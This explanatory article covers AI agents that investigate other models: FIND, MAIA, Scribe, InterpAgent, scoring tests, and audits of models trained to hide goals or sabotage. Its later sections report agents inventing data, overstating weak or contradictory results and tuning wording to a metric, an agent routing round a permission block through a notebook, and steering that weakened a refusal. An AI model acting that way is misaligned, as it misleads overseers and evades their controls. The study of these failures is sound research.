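# AI assistants that investigate other AI models and explain the findings to people

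## What an interpretability assistant is

An interpretability assistant is an AI agent that runs experiments on another AI model and explains the results to a person. Developers specify how a modern language model learns, but training sets its billions of internal numbers, so the model can behave in ways its developers did not plan and do not understand. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what such a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. This work takes specialist knowledge, a lot of code and many small experiments, and language models can now do some of it.

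Suppose a developer notices that a chatbot often recommends bottled water and asks an assistant why. The chatbot is the target model, meaning the model under investigation, and its only role is to produce answers when the assistant runs it. The assistant chooses and runs experiments, reads the results and writes an explanation. The developer then decides whether to believe the explanation, and whether to retrain the chatbot, release it as it is or ask for more evidence.

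The bottled water example comes from a real investigation, though no developer was asking about the model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that worked alone to examine a model researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. An interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then checked and confirmed this.

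### Agents and their tools

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the text it reads next. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes agents, in which the language model directs its own process and chooses its tools, from workflows, in which language models fill in the steps of a path that programmers set in advance.

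An interpretability assistant's commands are experiments on the target model. The simplest is prompting. For example, the assistant might ask a chatbot about a hike, a dinner party and an office move, and count how often it mentions bottled water. The assistant might then delete the word "hot" from the hiking question and count again. Prompting is a black-box tool because it needs only the target's inputs and outputs.

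White-box tools read or change the target's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The target represents each token as a long list of these numbers, and each layer of the network adds its own contribution to the list. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that are active for some recognisable kind of input or output. A sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, searches for features by learning a large dictionary of directions *D*. It approximates each list of activations *h* as *h* ≈ *Dz*, where nearly all the entries of *z* are zero, so only a few directions are active at any one token. If one of them is active whenever the text mentions drinks in plastic bottles, the assistant can investigate it further.

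A direction found by the autoencoder may be a false lead. It comes without a label, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate it and guess what they have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, also warns that many extracted features may play no causal part in what the model does.

Attention patterns show how much the model draws on each of the other tokens when it updates a given one, though researchers have argued for years over whether these patterns explain anything. The model's last step turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if the computation stopped there. It might show that "bottled" already ranks first halfway through the network. That would be suggestive, but Barez and colleagues point out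 that the logit lens shows information that somebody can recover from the activations, which the model itself may never use.

To show that part of a model matters, an investigator has to interfere with it. Activation patching uses two prompts, for example one that leads the model to mention bottled water and a nearly identical one that does not. The tool copies one component's activations from the second run into the first and measures what changes. If *M* is a score for how strongly the model favours the word "bottled", the component's effect is *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run), and a large effect is evidence that the component contributes. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to see whether the output changes with it. Even if a direction strengthens and weakens a behaviour, it may be only one of several places where the model represents that behaviour,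 as Barez and colleagues note about the direction that controls refusals.

### What makes a system an assistant

An interpretability assistant does three things: it chooses each experiment based on what it has found so far, interprets the results as a claim about the target model, and reports to a person who decides what to do about the claim. Checking for all three identifies these systems more reliably than going by their names, because researchers use similar names for different systems. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses "Investigator Agent" for a model that reads a ready-made sample of texts and writes one description. Other researchers use much the same words for a system that works through an open question over many steps.

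The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) chooses its own experiments within a prescribed procedure. It starts with logit-lens results and attention patterns for the model it is to explain. After every new result, its instructions require it to propose two to five hypotheses and experiments that would show which is most likely. It must also use patching after the first observations, but it decides which component to patch and which hypothesis to test.

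Scribe, an agent from the interpretability company Goodfire, had a more open-ended task. Goodfire's *You and your research agent* describes a single trial in which the company's researchers gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe returned several candidates and a figure. The trial clearly meets all three conditions, though the account is Goodfire's own. One of the candidates, a feature for ribosomal RNA, was unusually easy to check because Goodfire's researchers and the Arc Institute had already found it.

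A fixed labelling pipeline doesn't count as an interpretability assistant because it doesn't choose its own experiments. In the classical version, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "Python code that handles files". A second model uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. The description's score is how closely the predicted activity matches the real activity. The pipeline runs the same steps on every feature, which makes it cheap to run at scale but leaves it unable to follow up on surprising results.

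An agent that can follow up surprises won't necessarily produce better descriptions. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that descriptions from a labelling tool called Delphi failed 38% of the time. They built an agent to form hypotheses, run causal experiments and refine its descriptions, and it scored about the same as Delphi. They suggest that the agent may have been too weak, or that the scores may have a ceiling that hides improvement. In either case, the condition classifies systems by how they work and doesn't guarantee quality.

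An autonomous auditor may run the same experiments as an assistant. In both, an investigator agent chooses and runs the experiments, and it can work with or without a person present. Anthropic built its investigator to work without a person and tested it on implanted behaviours, which researchers train into a model so that the right answer is known. Such a test measures whether the agent found the right answer, but it does not measure whether a reader would understand the agent's report or notice an error in it.

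The person who reads an assistant's findings can change the outcome of an investigation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) studied one researcher working with an auditing agent. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of three models trained to sabotage their developer, and the researcher caught the other two by reading individual transcripts. The study covered only one person and one set of five models, but it tested a person and an agent together, whereas most experiments in this field test agents alone. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda, gives the person a larger role. It proposes a system in which experts in fields such as medicine or law could question a model's behaviour, receive explanations in the terms of their field and order corrections.

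The developer could also ask the chatbot directly why it likes bottled water, and its answer might be true. There is some evidence that language models have access to their own internal states, since they can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. But in another experiment that Barez and colleagues review, models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. The survey rates self-reports as weak evidence that needs independent checking. They are especially unreliable when a model has been trained to keep a secret and is asked about it. An assistant can still ask the target model, provided it treats the reply as a hypothesis and tests it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes something closer to self-explanation.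 In its "agentic interpretability", a language model learns through dialogue what the user understands and uses this to help the user understand the model.

### Hard cases

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the demonstration track of AAAI, a large AI conference, describes its system as an agentic assistant for interpretability. The system is the hardest to classify. The user uploads a model and types a question into a chat window. A language model called the orchestrator rewrites the question. A router then compares a numerical encoding of the rewritten question with encodings of four modules' descriptions and picks the closest match. Two of the modules display attention patterns and other activations, one looks up research literature, and one, BiasEval, scores the uploaded model's output for toxicity and demographic bias. The orchestrator then explains the module's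 results in plain language.

Prasai and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a user asks how the model attends across tokens for the word "she". The router selects a module, the orchestrator writes a sentence about Maria, who went to the library because she needed a book, and the module draws the attention map. In the second, the user asks whether the model shows gender bias. The router selects BiasEval, the orchestrator picks one of its three kinds of score, and the module runs the target model on prompts from a standard dataset. In the paper's illustration, the answer is that the model continues text about men 35.4% less positively than text about women.

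KnowThyself falls just outside the definition because it interprets results and reports to a person but doesn't choose experiments in any strong sense. It picks a module and a score and invents a sentence, but the published design has no step in which one result determines the next measurement. Anthropic's guide lists routing, where software classifies a request and passes it to a specialised process, among the workflows. With KnowThyself, the user has to plan any follow-up. For example, a user who wonders whether the 35.4% gap would hold for a different set of prompts has to think of that test and ask for it.

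Like every system inside it, the assistant can offer an explanation without testing it. In the Maria example, the explanation uses a few attention weights to suggest that the model is recognising "Maria" as the subject of the sentence. Patching could test that claim, but the workflow ends without any test. The paper describes what the system can do but reports no trial with users, so it is unknown whether the system helps people understand their models better.

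A system with fixed routing rules can still qualify as an interpretability assistant. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) follows rules about which of two sub-agents to call, depending on the files that the user supplies. It qualifies because it calls them inside a loop that refines explanations and tests hypotheses. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) falls between the two designs. The researchers fix the stages of the inquiry and forbid causal interventions in the observation stage. Within that stage, the agent plans what to characterise, which steps to take, which activations to use and what result to expect. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement in general terms, where people set the overall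 path and the agent decides freely within each step. This agent also qualifies, because it designs the measurement within those limits, much as a human scientist does under a laboratory protocol.

An agent that only prompts the target also counts as an interpretability assistant. The auditor agent in Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, cannot see activations, but it can send messages, set the target's background instructions, invent tools and fake their results, and return to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different approach. Prompting cannot show which internal computation produced an answer. It can show that bottled water appears in answers when a question mentions heat and disappears when it does not, which is all the developer needs for many decisions. Excluding such agents would also exclude some of the best performers. *AuditBench* (2026) compared tools for investigator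 agents on 56 target models with hidden behaviours, and tools that help an agent generate varied prompts did best overall. Treutlein and colleagues used an internal version of Petri, so the person and agent they successfully paired worked without a white-box tool.

An agent that only reads transcripts falls outside the definition because it doesn't test what it suspects. CHIVE, a system that Anthropic built to explain odd behaviour in language models, does both. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a model reads them and flags anything unexpected. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each oddity, editing the prompt and sampling the target again. If every transcript that features bottled water also mentions both heat and travel, reading cannot show which of the two is the cause, but testing an edited prompt might.

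In the same project, however, no predictor with access to interpretability tools outperformed one that saw only the transcript. An assistant with impressive white-box tools may know no more about the target than a careful reader of the transcript, and its report may look much better founded than it is.

The developer with the bottled-water report therefore needs to ask whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the target model does and why, rather than just sounding right. Experiments on agents alone can do much to answer this. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether the developer knows when to doubt the report, and whether the developer and the assistant do better together than either would alone.

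## How an agent plans and runs an investigation

The agent takes a question, gathers initial evidence and writes down rival hypotheses that would explain it. It then runs an experiment whose result should depend on which hypothesis is true, and revises its hypotheses based on the result. It repeats this cycle until it decides to stop, then writes a report. Almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from agents working alone. The main exception is Goodfire's account of its researchers working with Scribe, which describes their experience but includes no controlled comparison.

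### An unknown function with a hidden exception

The loop is easiest to follow on a target small enough to work out by hand. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of more than 2,000 such targets and an "automated interpretability agent" to investigate them. Each target is a function that stands in for part of a neural network. The agent can run the function but cannot look inside it. The researchers know the rule behind each function, so they can grade the agent's description. The functions take numbers, strings of letters, or words. One of the word functions, for example, returns a high value for anything to do with road transport. Some of the numeric functions follow one rule except on a short interval, where they return noise.

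Here is a made-up function of that last kind. It accepts numbers from −128 to 128 and follows the rule

*f*(*x*) = 2*x* + 10,

except that between 37 and 49 it returns roughly 10 whatever the input. (FIND fills such intervals with values close to the function's average, which in this case is 10.) The question, as in FIND's own prompt, is what the function does and whether it behaves differently on some interval. For first evidence, the agent tries seven widely spaced inputs.

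| *x* | −128 | −100 | −50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) | −246 | −190 | −90 | 10 | 110 | 210 | 266 |

All seven results lie exactly on the line 2*x* + 10, but they would fit equally well if the function departed from the line somewhere between the tested inputs. To distinguish between these two hypotheses, the agent has to test inputs in those gaps.

Suppose the agent tests evenly spaced inputs a distance *s* apart. If an interval of length *L* could lie anywhere, the chance that at least one input lands in it is *L*/*s*, up to a maximum of 1. Here *L* is 12, so a spacing of 50 gives a 24% chance of seeing the exception, and a spacing of 10 makes it certain. The agent uses the finer spacing, testing 25 inputs from −120 to 120, and gets about 10 at *x* = 40, where the line predicts 90. It repeats the test in case the first result was a fluke, then tries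 every whole number from 30 to 50. These tests show that the exception starts between 36 and 37 and ends between 49 and 50, so the agent can now report it and its bounds. Twenty-five inputs picked at random would have missed the interval about 30% of the time, because (1 − 12/256)²⁵ ≈ 0.30.

An agent investigating a chatbot has to guess where an exception might lie, because it can't cover all the prompts a person might send evenly, as it can a number line.

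Missing the interval would barely affect FIND's score for numeric functions. The agent submits code *g* that imitates the function *f*, and the score is the average of (*f* − *g*)² divided by the average of *f*². A score below 0.1 counts as a success. An agent that submitted the plain line in this example would score about 0.016 and pass.

Even with that tolerance, the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, passed on only 33% of the numeric functions, and it failed to adequately describe 48% of all the functions. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agents tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local detail, including small corrupted regions. Much stronger models than GPT-4 exist now, so the 48% figure is dated, but a stronger model that tested only those seven inputs would still miss the interval.

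### MAIA

The FIND agent had a single tool, a command that ran the function on inputs the agent chose. A year later, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent with a full set of tools for investigating real neural networks. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and investigates models that process images.

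MAIA writes short Python programs that combine ready-made tools. One tool finds the 15 images in a standard collection that most strongly activate a given neuron, a single unit of the network. Others generate new images from a description or edit existing ones. For a neuron that seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA compared images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the images. The copy isn't given MAIA's hypotheses, so they can't influence its description. A log makes the results of each experiment available to later ones.

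The researchers built 85 artificial neurons with known labels to test the agent, MAIA. They compared it with MILAN, an earlier labeller that describes a fixed set of images and runs no experiments, and with human experts who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. Other people then saw the true label beside two descriptions and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. None of the people in the study investigated a neuron together with MAIA.

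The findings also had some practical use. The researchers took a classifier that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly by the image backgrounds, and asked MAIA which of 50 neurons responded to the breed alone. MAIA picked 22. A simple classifier that used only those 22 was 84% accurate on dogs with switched backgrounds, compared with 73% for the original model. Picking 22 neurons by a standard statistical method gave 76%.

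MAIA's tools limited what it could learn. Its image generator sometimes drew a flag when MAIA asked for a flagpole without one, and MAIA's descriptions improved when the researchers switched to a better generator. They also found that MAIA needed human supervision, because it favoured evidence for its current hypothesis and drew conclusions from too few examples.

### Where the loop goes wrong

The question can mislead an agent if it leaves out what the person already knows. Goodfire points out that much of the background to a research question is in chat threads and researchers' memories, including ideas the team has already tried and dropped. An agent without this background may spend its effort retrying one of those ideas.

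The first evidence an agent sees matters because it affects where the agent looks next. The FIND agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders. When Schwettmann and colleagues instead supplied ten starting words, two of them relevant, GPT-4's score on these functions rose from 56% to 89%. Letting the agent then run experiments did not raise the score further. Combining the two did help on functions that encode facts, such as the capital of each country, where the score was 74% with starting examples alone, 78% with experiments alone and 92% with both.

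Forming hypotheses seems to be the easy part of an investigation for recent models. HyVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, explains parts of small networks whose workings the researchers already know. For 17 network parts, human raters scored how well HyVE's hypotheses followed from its observations. The average was 1.94 out of 2 with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro running the agent.

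The next step, designing and running a test, went worse. In one case HyVE was explaining a part of a network that detects spam keywords. It guessed that this part combined information from earlier words, and planned to disable one neuron and alter the part's activations to see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the part mattered, but not whether it used earlier words. An investigation needs both sound plans and working code, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were each strong at only one. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time but scored 1.24 for its plans.

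An agent can also run the right test and misread the result. One FIND function stays near 9.7, falls steeply around *x* = 6 and levels off at 0.7. The GPT-4 agent sensibly tested every whole number from −50 to 50. Its results showed the fall, with 8.05 at *x* = 5 and 1.23 at *x* = 7, but it reported that the fall happened between −6 and 0.

An agent can't easily tell when to stop, because an explanation can pass a test and still be incomplete. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a descendant of MAIA that has to check its conclusion before it stops. SAIA generates new images with and without the supposed cause, and reopens the investigation if the target model's scores don't differ enough. The researchers tried it on ten models that each relied on two attributes. Five needed both attributes to respond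 fully (for example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach), and SAIA found both in 80% of cases. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20% of cases. A MAIA-style agent without the check never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA stopped once it had found one attribute. Wooden benches do score high, so a report that mentions only wood can pass the check.

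Other agents stop because they run out of turns. HyVE gets three attempts at each part of the network and then keeps its latest hypothesis, even if no test has supported it. The version of MAIA in *AnyBottle* (2026) is told to conclude after 25 rounds. Unless the report mentions the limit, a reader may assume the agent stopped because it had finished investigating.

An agent can misstate sound measurements in its report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by an agent built on Scribe. In one, the agent had picked out the parts of a model that supposedly carried out a task. When it tested those parts, they achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance, yet the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In another, the agent calculated a score of 0.66 from only the first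 20 examples and didn't mention this. The full data gave 0.72. An attentive reader could catch the first error from the numbers, but catching the second would require reading or rerunning the code.

### Scribe and the problem of optimism

Scribe, Goodfire's agent, works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds code, results and comments together and keeps everything in memory between steps. Large models can take minutes to load, and an agent that runs separate scripts has to reload the model after every trivial error, while Scribe can fix one line and carry on. The notebook also records the work in the order it happened. Goodfire found that agents working without one left behind a clutter of nearly identical files and loose images.

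In the Evo 2 trial, the company wanted to see how Scribe would break down a very open question and how long it would keep working on it. Scribe found a ribosomal RNA feature, number 2812, that matches the one in the Evo 2 paper, which is good evidence that this finding is right. The match doesn't show how many of Scribe's other candidates were right, and those are the ones a researcher would need help with.

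Goodfire's researchers point out that research has no equivalent of the test suite a coding agent can run to check its code, and they find that agents tend to be too optimistic. An agent that can't download a dataset might invent data and plot the trend it expected to see. It might describe an F1 score of 0.5, a mediocre result on a scale from 0 to 1, as "meaningful signal", or build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. It might also accept a perfect score caused by a bug.

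Goodfire's partial remedy is a second model that acts as a critic. It can review the finished work, interrupt when it spots a shortcut, or discuss the session with the researcher while the agent works. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire gives no figures for how many errors the critics catch or miss. It still describes human checking as the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

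### InterpAgent

Most of these agents start with a particular neuron, feature or function to explain, but a person with a question about a whole model usually doesn't know which of these to examine. InterpAgent, which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando describe in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, divides the work between two sub-agents. FeatureFinder searches for features worth explaining, FeatureExplainer works out what they respond to, and a supervisor passes requests and results between them.

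FeatureFinder needs prompts that someone has sorted into groups, such as Spanish, French and German. It measures how active each feature is on every prompt and runs a statistical test for features that are more active in one group than in the rest. Some of the thousands of features will pass by chance, so it corrects for the number of tests and discards small differences. A language model then screens the remaining features. For the Semitic languages, the statistics produced 3,394 candidates and the screening kept 6.

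FeatureExplainer begins with the kind of label that a fixed pipeline produces. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them all through the target. It scores each hypothesis *h* on seven measures, such as how well another model can use the label to pick out activating texts. If *r*ₘ(*h*) is the hypothesis's rank on measure *m*, its overall position is the average:

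*r̄*(*h*) = (1/7) Σ *r*ₘ(*h*).

The agent looks at the weakest scores and proposes revisions. It stops when the same hypothesis stays ranked first, its average rank improves by less than half a place, and new prompts produce no more counterexamples. It also stops if its budget runs out. If two different explanations do about equally well, it reports both. For one feature, the first label was "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology. The agent revised it to informal French in discussions of technology.

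Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed against up to four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's result roughly matches that, Claude's is only slightly higher on a sample of 60 features, and GPT-4o mini's is well below. The win rates therefore don't show that revision generally helps, although the French example looks like a real improvement.

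A comparison with human work was more informative. Other researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons that help a small model close quotation marks in Python code. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes. One of the two it missed is active for both single and double quotes. FeatureFinder looks for differences between groups, and it had put single and double quotes in separate groups, so it could not detect a neuron that treats them alike.

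InterpAgent can also steer a feature, and in one demonstration this weakened a refusal to answer a question about explosives. But the steering test is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking, so even a top-ranked label may belong to a feature that has no causal effect on the output.

### Design choices and what they cost

| System | Tools | Agents | Record outside the conversation | When a person is involved |
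|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND agent | One command | One | None | Reads the result |
| MAIA | Fixed set, combined in Python | One, plus fresh copies to describe images | Log of chosen results | Sets the task, reads the result |
| Scribe | Free code notebook | One, with optional critics | Notebook | During the run or afterwards |
| InterpAgent | Fixed procedures run in Python | Supervisor and two sub-agents | All prompts, scores and interventions | Sets the task, supplies missing inputs |

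A fixed set of tools or stages restricts what an agent can discover, but it can also make the agent do tedious work, such as testing its explanations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the same tasks and information as HyVE but no required stages. It tested its explanation by changing something inside the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It described the individual parts less well than HyVE did but identified the overall task just as often, 77% of the time, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested it.

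Giving agents freedom also creates a security risk. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked by a permission setting, and then run the same command through the notebook, where the setting didn't apply.

Dividing the work among several agents keeps each one's context short, and a fresh model isn't committed to the first one's hypothesis. But it takes more computation. InterpAgent makes 13 model calls per feature, compared with one for an ordinary label, and costs 34 times as much, though still less than a cent per feature with GPT-4o mini. More agents don't always do better than one careful agent. In tests by Li and colleagues, SAIA's explanations predicted the target's behaviour better than the best explanations from ten MAIA-style agents working independently.

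A long investigation produces more text than a model can read at once, so the agent needs notes. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which repeatedly redesigns small prediction models to make them easier to interpret, records each attempt and its scores in a spreadsheet file. Software prompts it to continue whenever it stops, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. MAIA chooses what to log, which saves space but means it may leave out a result that matters later. InterpAgent logs everything, but somebody has to read the log for it to serve as a check. Goodfire still counts long-term memory among the most serious limits of its agents, since no instruction file can hold what a colleague learns during a project.

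A researcher who checks an investigation as it runs can correct mistakes early, but this slows the work. Scribe began as an assistant that ran a few steps, discussed them with a researcher and continued. Goodfire later built a version that runs unsupervised so that several could work in parallel, and unread results began to pile up. The company considers this backlog fairly harmless because an unread experiment doesn't stop researchers from doing related work. That may be true inside a research team, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to read the report. None of these teams measured whether people catch more errors by following an investigation or by reading about it afterwards.

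## What makes an agent's explanation correct

Suppose the report on the bottled-water chatbot contains this sentence: "Feature 4012 represents drinks in plastic bottles, and it makes the model recommend bottled water when a question mentions heat." The developer could run new text through the model to see whether the feature is active where the text mentions bottled drinks and inactive elsewhere. They could switch the feature off to see whether the recommendations stop. They could ask experienced interpretability researchers whether they would describe the feature the same way. They could also test whether the explanation helps them predict which questions will set off a recommendation.

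These checks apply four standards: whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, names the cause of an output, agrees with human experts, and is usable by a person. An explanation can meet one standard and fail another. A faithful explanation has to be right about the cause, but most published scores measure prediction, which is much easier to test. Almost all the evidence comes from agents and labelling pipelines working alone. One study showed people a display of a model's internal activity, but none of the evidence comes from a person and an agent working together.

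### Predicting when a feature is active

In the original test of a label, called simulation, a second model predicts the feature's activity from the label. Simulation is slow and takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing. They released both in Delphi, the labelling tool that Parkhamchuk and Payne later tried to beat.

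In detection, a scorer model reads the description and a passage of text, and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer answers whether the marks are in the right places. One common way to grade the answers is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of true cases accepted + share of false cases rejected).

A scorer that guesses gets 50%. A description that names the right words but not the contexts that matter can do well on the fuzzing test and worse on the detection test.

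Both scores correlate somewhat with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well descriptions of 81 features fitted passages of text. The correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A description can get a perfect score on a simulation test and still be wrong about half of what it covers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The test it examines used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five picked at random. The description is wrong about "2001", but the test can detect this only if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of detecting the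 error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 real descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. All had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On new sentences, the neurons were active for only 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. For example, "geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to Paris.

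The way researchers build a test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site had cut most of its passages so that the token with the strongest activity was in the middle. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The rule's score drops to 88.0% under a different assumption about where they fell.

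The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, since they rarely chose the wrong answer in the few cases where the middle token pointed to it. But a high score is weak evidence for an explanation unless the same test would give a lower score without it. Chen made that comparison on passages cut at random places, where the shortcut doesn't work. One scorer's simulated activity had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it read the right explanations, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among features. The explanations did contain information, though much less than the stored scores suggest.

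A predictable feature may also have nothing to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. In many settings, the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

### Naming the cause of an output

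Activation patching can test a claim about causes. Huang and colleagues used it on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, then patching in their values from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers swapped the values of groups of neurons that GPT-4 had confidently described as about the relevant concept. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. Neurons picked by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layer did contain neurons that affected the model's answers, but GPT-4's descriptions did not identify them reliably.

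Barez and colleagues propose three measures for a causal claim about a set of components *S* and a behaviour *B*. Let *M* be the strength of the behaviour. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when *S* is disabled, and sufficiency is the share that remains when everything except *S* is disabled:

necessity = 1 − *M*(without *S*) / *M*(normal)

sufficiency = *M*(only *S*) / *M*(normal)

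Specificity is the effect of changing *S* on the behaviour in question, divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. For example, if the chatbot recommends bottled water in 60% of its answers about hiking, and disabling feature 4012 lowers this to 15%, the feature's necessity is 0.75. If disabling everything else lowers it to 6%, the feature's sufficiency is only 0.1. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the feature, but also on other parts of the model. If disabling the feature also changed how often the chatbot recommends sunscreen by 15 percentage points, its specificity would be 45/(45 + 15) = 0.75.

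Some features are easier to describe by their effect on a model's output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, a pattern that is hard to spot in the preceding text, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the features they studied, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects on the output that were slightly easier to explain. An investigator that tries only to raise a fuzzing or detection score may therefore miss the most useful description of a feature.

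### Why careful explanations scored worst

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a research programme. They began by reading Delphi's explanations for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, one of the smaller Gemma models. They wanted each explanation to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in a sentence or two, hold up against attempts to disprove it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

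Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about the output. Two were factually wrong. For example, Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens that end in "u". The other three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for a feature the researchers described in 14 words. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria and graded the explanations themselves, so the 38% failure rate depends on their judgement.

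They then gave an agent tools meant to address these failures, which let it write passages designed to disprove its own hypothesis, steer the model and see which words a feature promotes. For 27 features, they compared the agent's explanations with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability experts, who could also test their own prompts and steer the model.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
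|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score compares a numerical encoding of the explanation with encodings of passages that do and don't activate the feature. The experts did almost as well as the others on this measure. Nearly all of their shortfall came from detection and fuzzing, where a language model applies the explanation to each passage.

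The experts wrote their explanations to meet the five criteria, and they included exceptions and causes that made the explanations harder for the scorer to apply. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was just "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For another, the expert explained that the feature predicts a word related to applications. That describes what the feature does, but it scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

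Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest activations often look tidy, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98%, are much messier. An explanation that covers the messy cases needs qualifications, which they think confused the scorer. One expert explanation, about grammatical words in unusual uses, scored only 30.5% on detection, although it had held up when the researchers tested it by hand. An uninformative explanation should score around 50%, so this one must have misled the scorer or been wrong about the test passages.

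The agent could check its score as it worked, and this affected what it did. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds and then reworded its explanation 45 times to gain 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used the steering tool, because learning about a feature's effect on the output did not improve its detection or fuzzing score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation, kept refining it and finished with a worse one.

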